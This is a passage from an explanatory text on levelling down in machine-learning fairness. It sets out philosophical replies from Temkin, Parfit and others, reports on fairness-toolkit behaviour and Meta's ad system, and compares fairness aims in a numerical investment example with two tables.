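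Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts that claim and argues against the assumption that makes it look absurd, that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. If sinners live better lives than saints, that seems bad in one respect, even if no available change would benefit anyone.

Mittelstadt and colleagues report two other replies. Campbell Brown asks critics to explain what it means for one thing to be better than another "in a respect", since the objection depends on that phrase. Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen interpret the principle of equality as favouring outcomes in which everyone is better off, so it doesn't recommend levelling down. Parfit also describes deontic egalitarians, who object to the wrongdoing behind an inequality instead of the inequality itself. They can deny that levelling down improves anything,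 but they need to know how a return gap arose to judge it.

Parfit (1997) describes an alternative, which is to give priority to people who are worse off without valuing equality for its own sake. He discusses Thomas Nagel's example of choosing which of two children to help, where it may be more urgent to help the worse-off child even though the other would benefit more. On the priority view, lowering group A's return to 4.74 is simply a loss.

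For case 1, the philosophical dispute may matter less than it seems. Both people who give priority to the worse off and egalitarians who give substantial weight to welfare would reject exact parity. They disagree about whether parity would achieve anything of value, but they agree about what the agency should do.

When parity is impossible under group-specific policies, the agency cannot reach it even by levelling down. In the pension example, parity would become possible if the administrators could cancel pensions, but this would make nobody better off.

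Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the machine learning field has adopted levelling down largely by accident. A rule that two groups' rates must be equal can be met at any rate from 0 to 100 per cent. Developers usually choose the most accurate system that meets the rule, and changing the least certain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy the least. If a cancer-screening system misses more cancers among Black patients, equalising the rates in this way means flagging more Black patients but also no longer flagging some white patients.

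Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In the examples they report, the rates became more equal because the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell. The usual reports give only the difference between groups, which hides any loss. They concede that these results alone do not show whether the losses were necessary.

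*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found a similar problem outside simulations. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to reduce differences between groups in who sees certain ads. In tests with real ads, results improved on the settlement's measures, but advertisers paid more and people saw fewer ads for opportunities.

Scarce resources make some losses to the better-off group necessary, such as when a training place moves from group A to group B. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes these losses from levelling down.

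Levelling down can serve a further purpose. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences until courts had settled whether the state's marriage law was valid. The suspension was meant to speed up marriage rights for same-sex couples. By contrast, when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all. If the reward counted only access to a pool, the groups' returns would be equal but would not measure the insult to Black residents.

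### Alternative aims in the investment example

In case 1, the agency can give group A any return from 0 to 8.18 and group B any return from 0 to 4.74. The table compares exact parity, at its highest common level, with four other aims:

| Aim | Return of A | Return of B | What counts as fair | What it leaves unaddressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parity | 4.74 | 4.74 | equal returns | group A's loss, which helps nobody |
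| Highest return for the worst-off group | 4.74 to 8.18 | 4.74 | no other policy does more for the worst-off group | the size of the gap |
| A minimum of 4 for each group | 4 to 8.18 | 4 to 4.74 | every group has enough | inequality above the minimum |
| Equal shortfall from each group's own best, at zero | 8.18 | 4.74 | the agency does all it can for both groups | why group B's best is lower |
| Changing the environment so that B rises as fast as A | 8.18 | 8.18 | equal returns without a loss to group A | the cost, and people who need help before the change |

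Maximising the worst-off group's return does not settle what group A receives. Any return from 4.74 to 8.18 satisfies the aim, so exact parity satisfies it too. Chen and colleagues use a family of welfare functions that can break this tie. For returns u_A and u_B, the function is

(u_A^(1−α) + u_B^(1−α))/(1−α)

where a larger α gives more weight to the worse-off group. (At α = 1, the sum of the logarithms replaces it.) Maximising the lowest return is the limit as α goes to infinity. For every finite α, the function increases with group A's return, so the agency chooses 8.18 and 4.74.

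No policy can guarantee both groups a minimum above 4.74. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that someone must also decide what the minimum applies to. It warns against requiring equal shares of each group to be above the minimum, because a decision-maker could meet this requirement by lowering the share in every group. The software toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) instead lets developers set a minimum for each group directly, such as detecting at least 70 per cent of cases.

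*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline return for each group, below which that group may not fall. This rules out levelling down. If group A's baseline in case 1 is its current return of 8.18, that is the only return it can still receive. Group B cannot reach 8.18, so parity is impossible. Parity is possible only if group A's baseline is no higher than 4.74.

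Equal shortfall is always achievable when groups do not compete, because the agency can give each group its own best return, which makes both shortfalls zero. In the two-state counterexample, they are zero under every policy, although the gap is c. Equal shortfall is therefore a reasonable test of the agency's conduct but a poor test of whether the groups' situation is fair. It can also mislead if the agency underestimates what group B could achieve. Unless the shortfalls must be as small as possible, it also allows levelling down. For example, returns of 4.74 for group A and 1.29 for group B give equal shortfalls of 3.44.

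Changing the environment is the only one of these aims that raises group B's return above 4.74. Raising group B's chance of finding steady work with investment from 0.1 to 0.2 per period would add 1.69 to its highest return and close nearly half of the gap. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 would add the remaining 1.75. The agency may not be able to make these changes itself, and it would still have to invest in group B afterwards.

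The aims differ more sharply when places are scarce. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the agency can support only half of all people until they find steady work. Each place is worth 8.18 to a member of group A and 4.74 to a member of group B:

| Aim | Share of A with a place | Share of B with a place | Return of A | Return of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 0% | 8.18 | 0 | 8.18 |
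| Equal shortfall | 63% | 37% | 5.18 | 1.74 | 6.92 |
| Welfare function with α = 1 | 50% | 50% | 4.09 | 2.37 | 6.46 |
| Exact parity, or highest return for the worst-off group | 37% | 63% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

Parity here gives group B every place it takes from group A, so it is not levelling down. It lowers the agency's total because places do less for group B. Equal shortfall favours group A because its members lose more without a place. If better training let group B rise as fast as group A, every division of the places would give a total of 8.18, and an even split would give each group 4.09.
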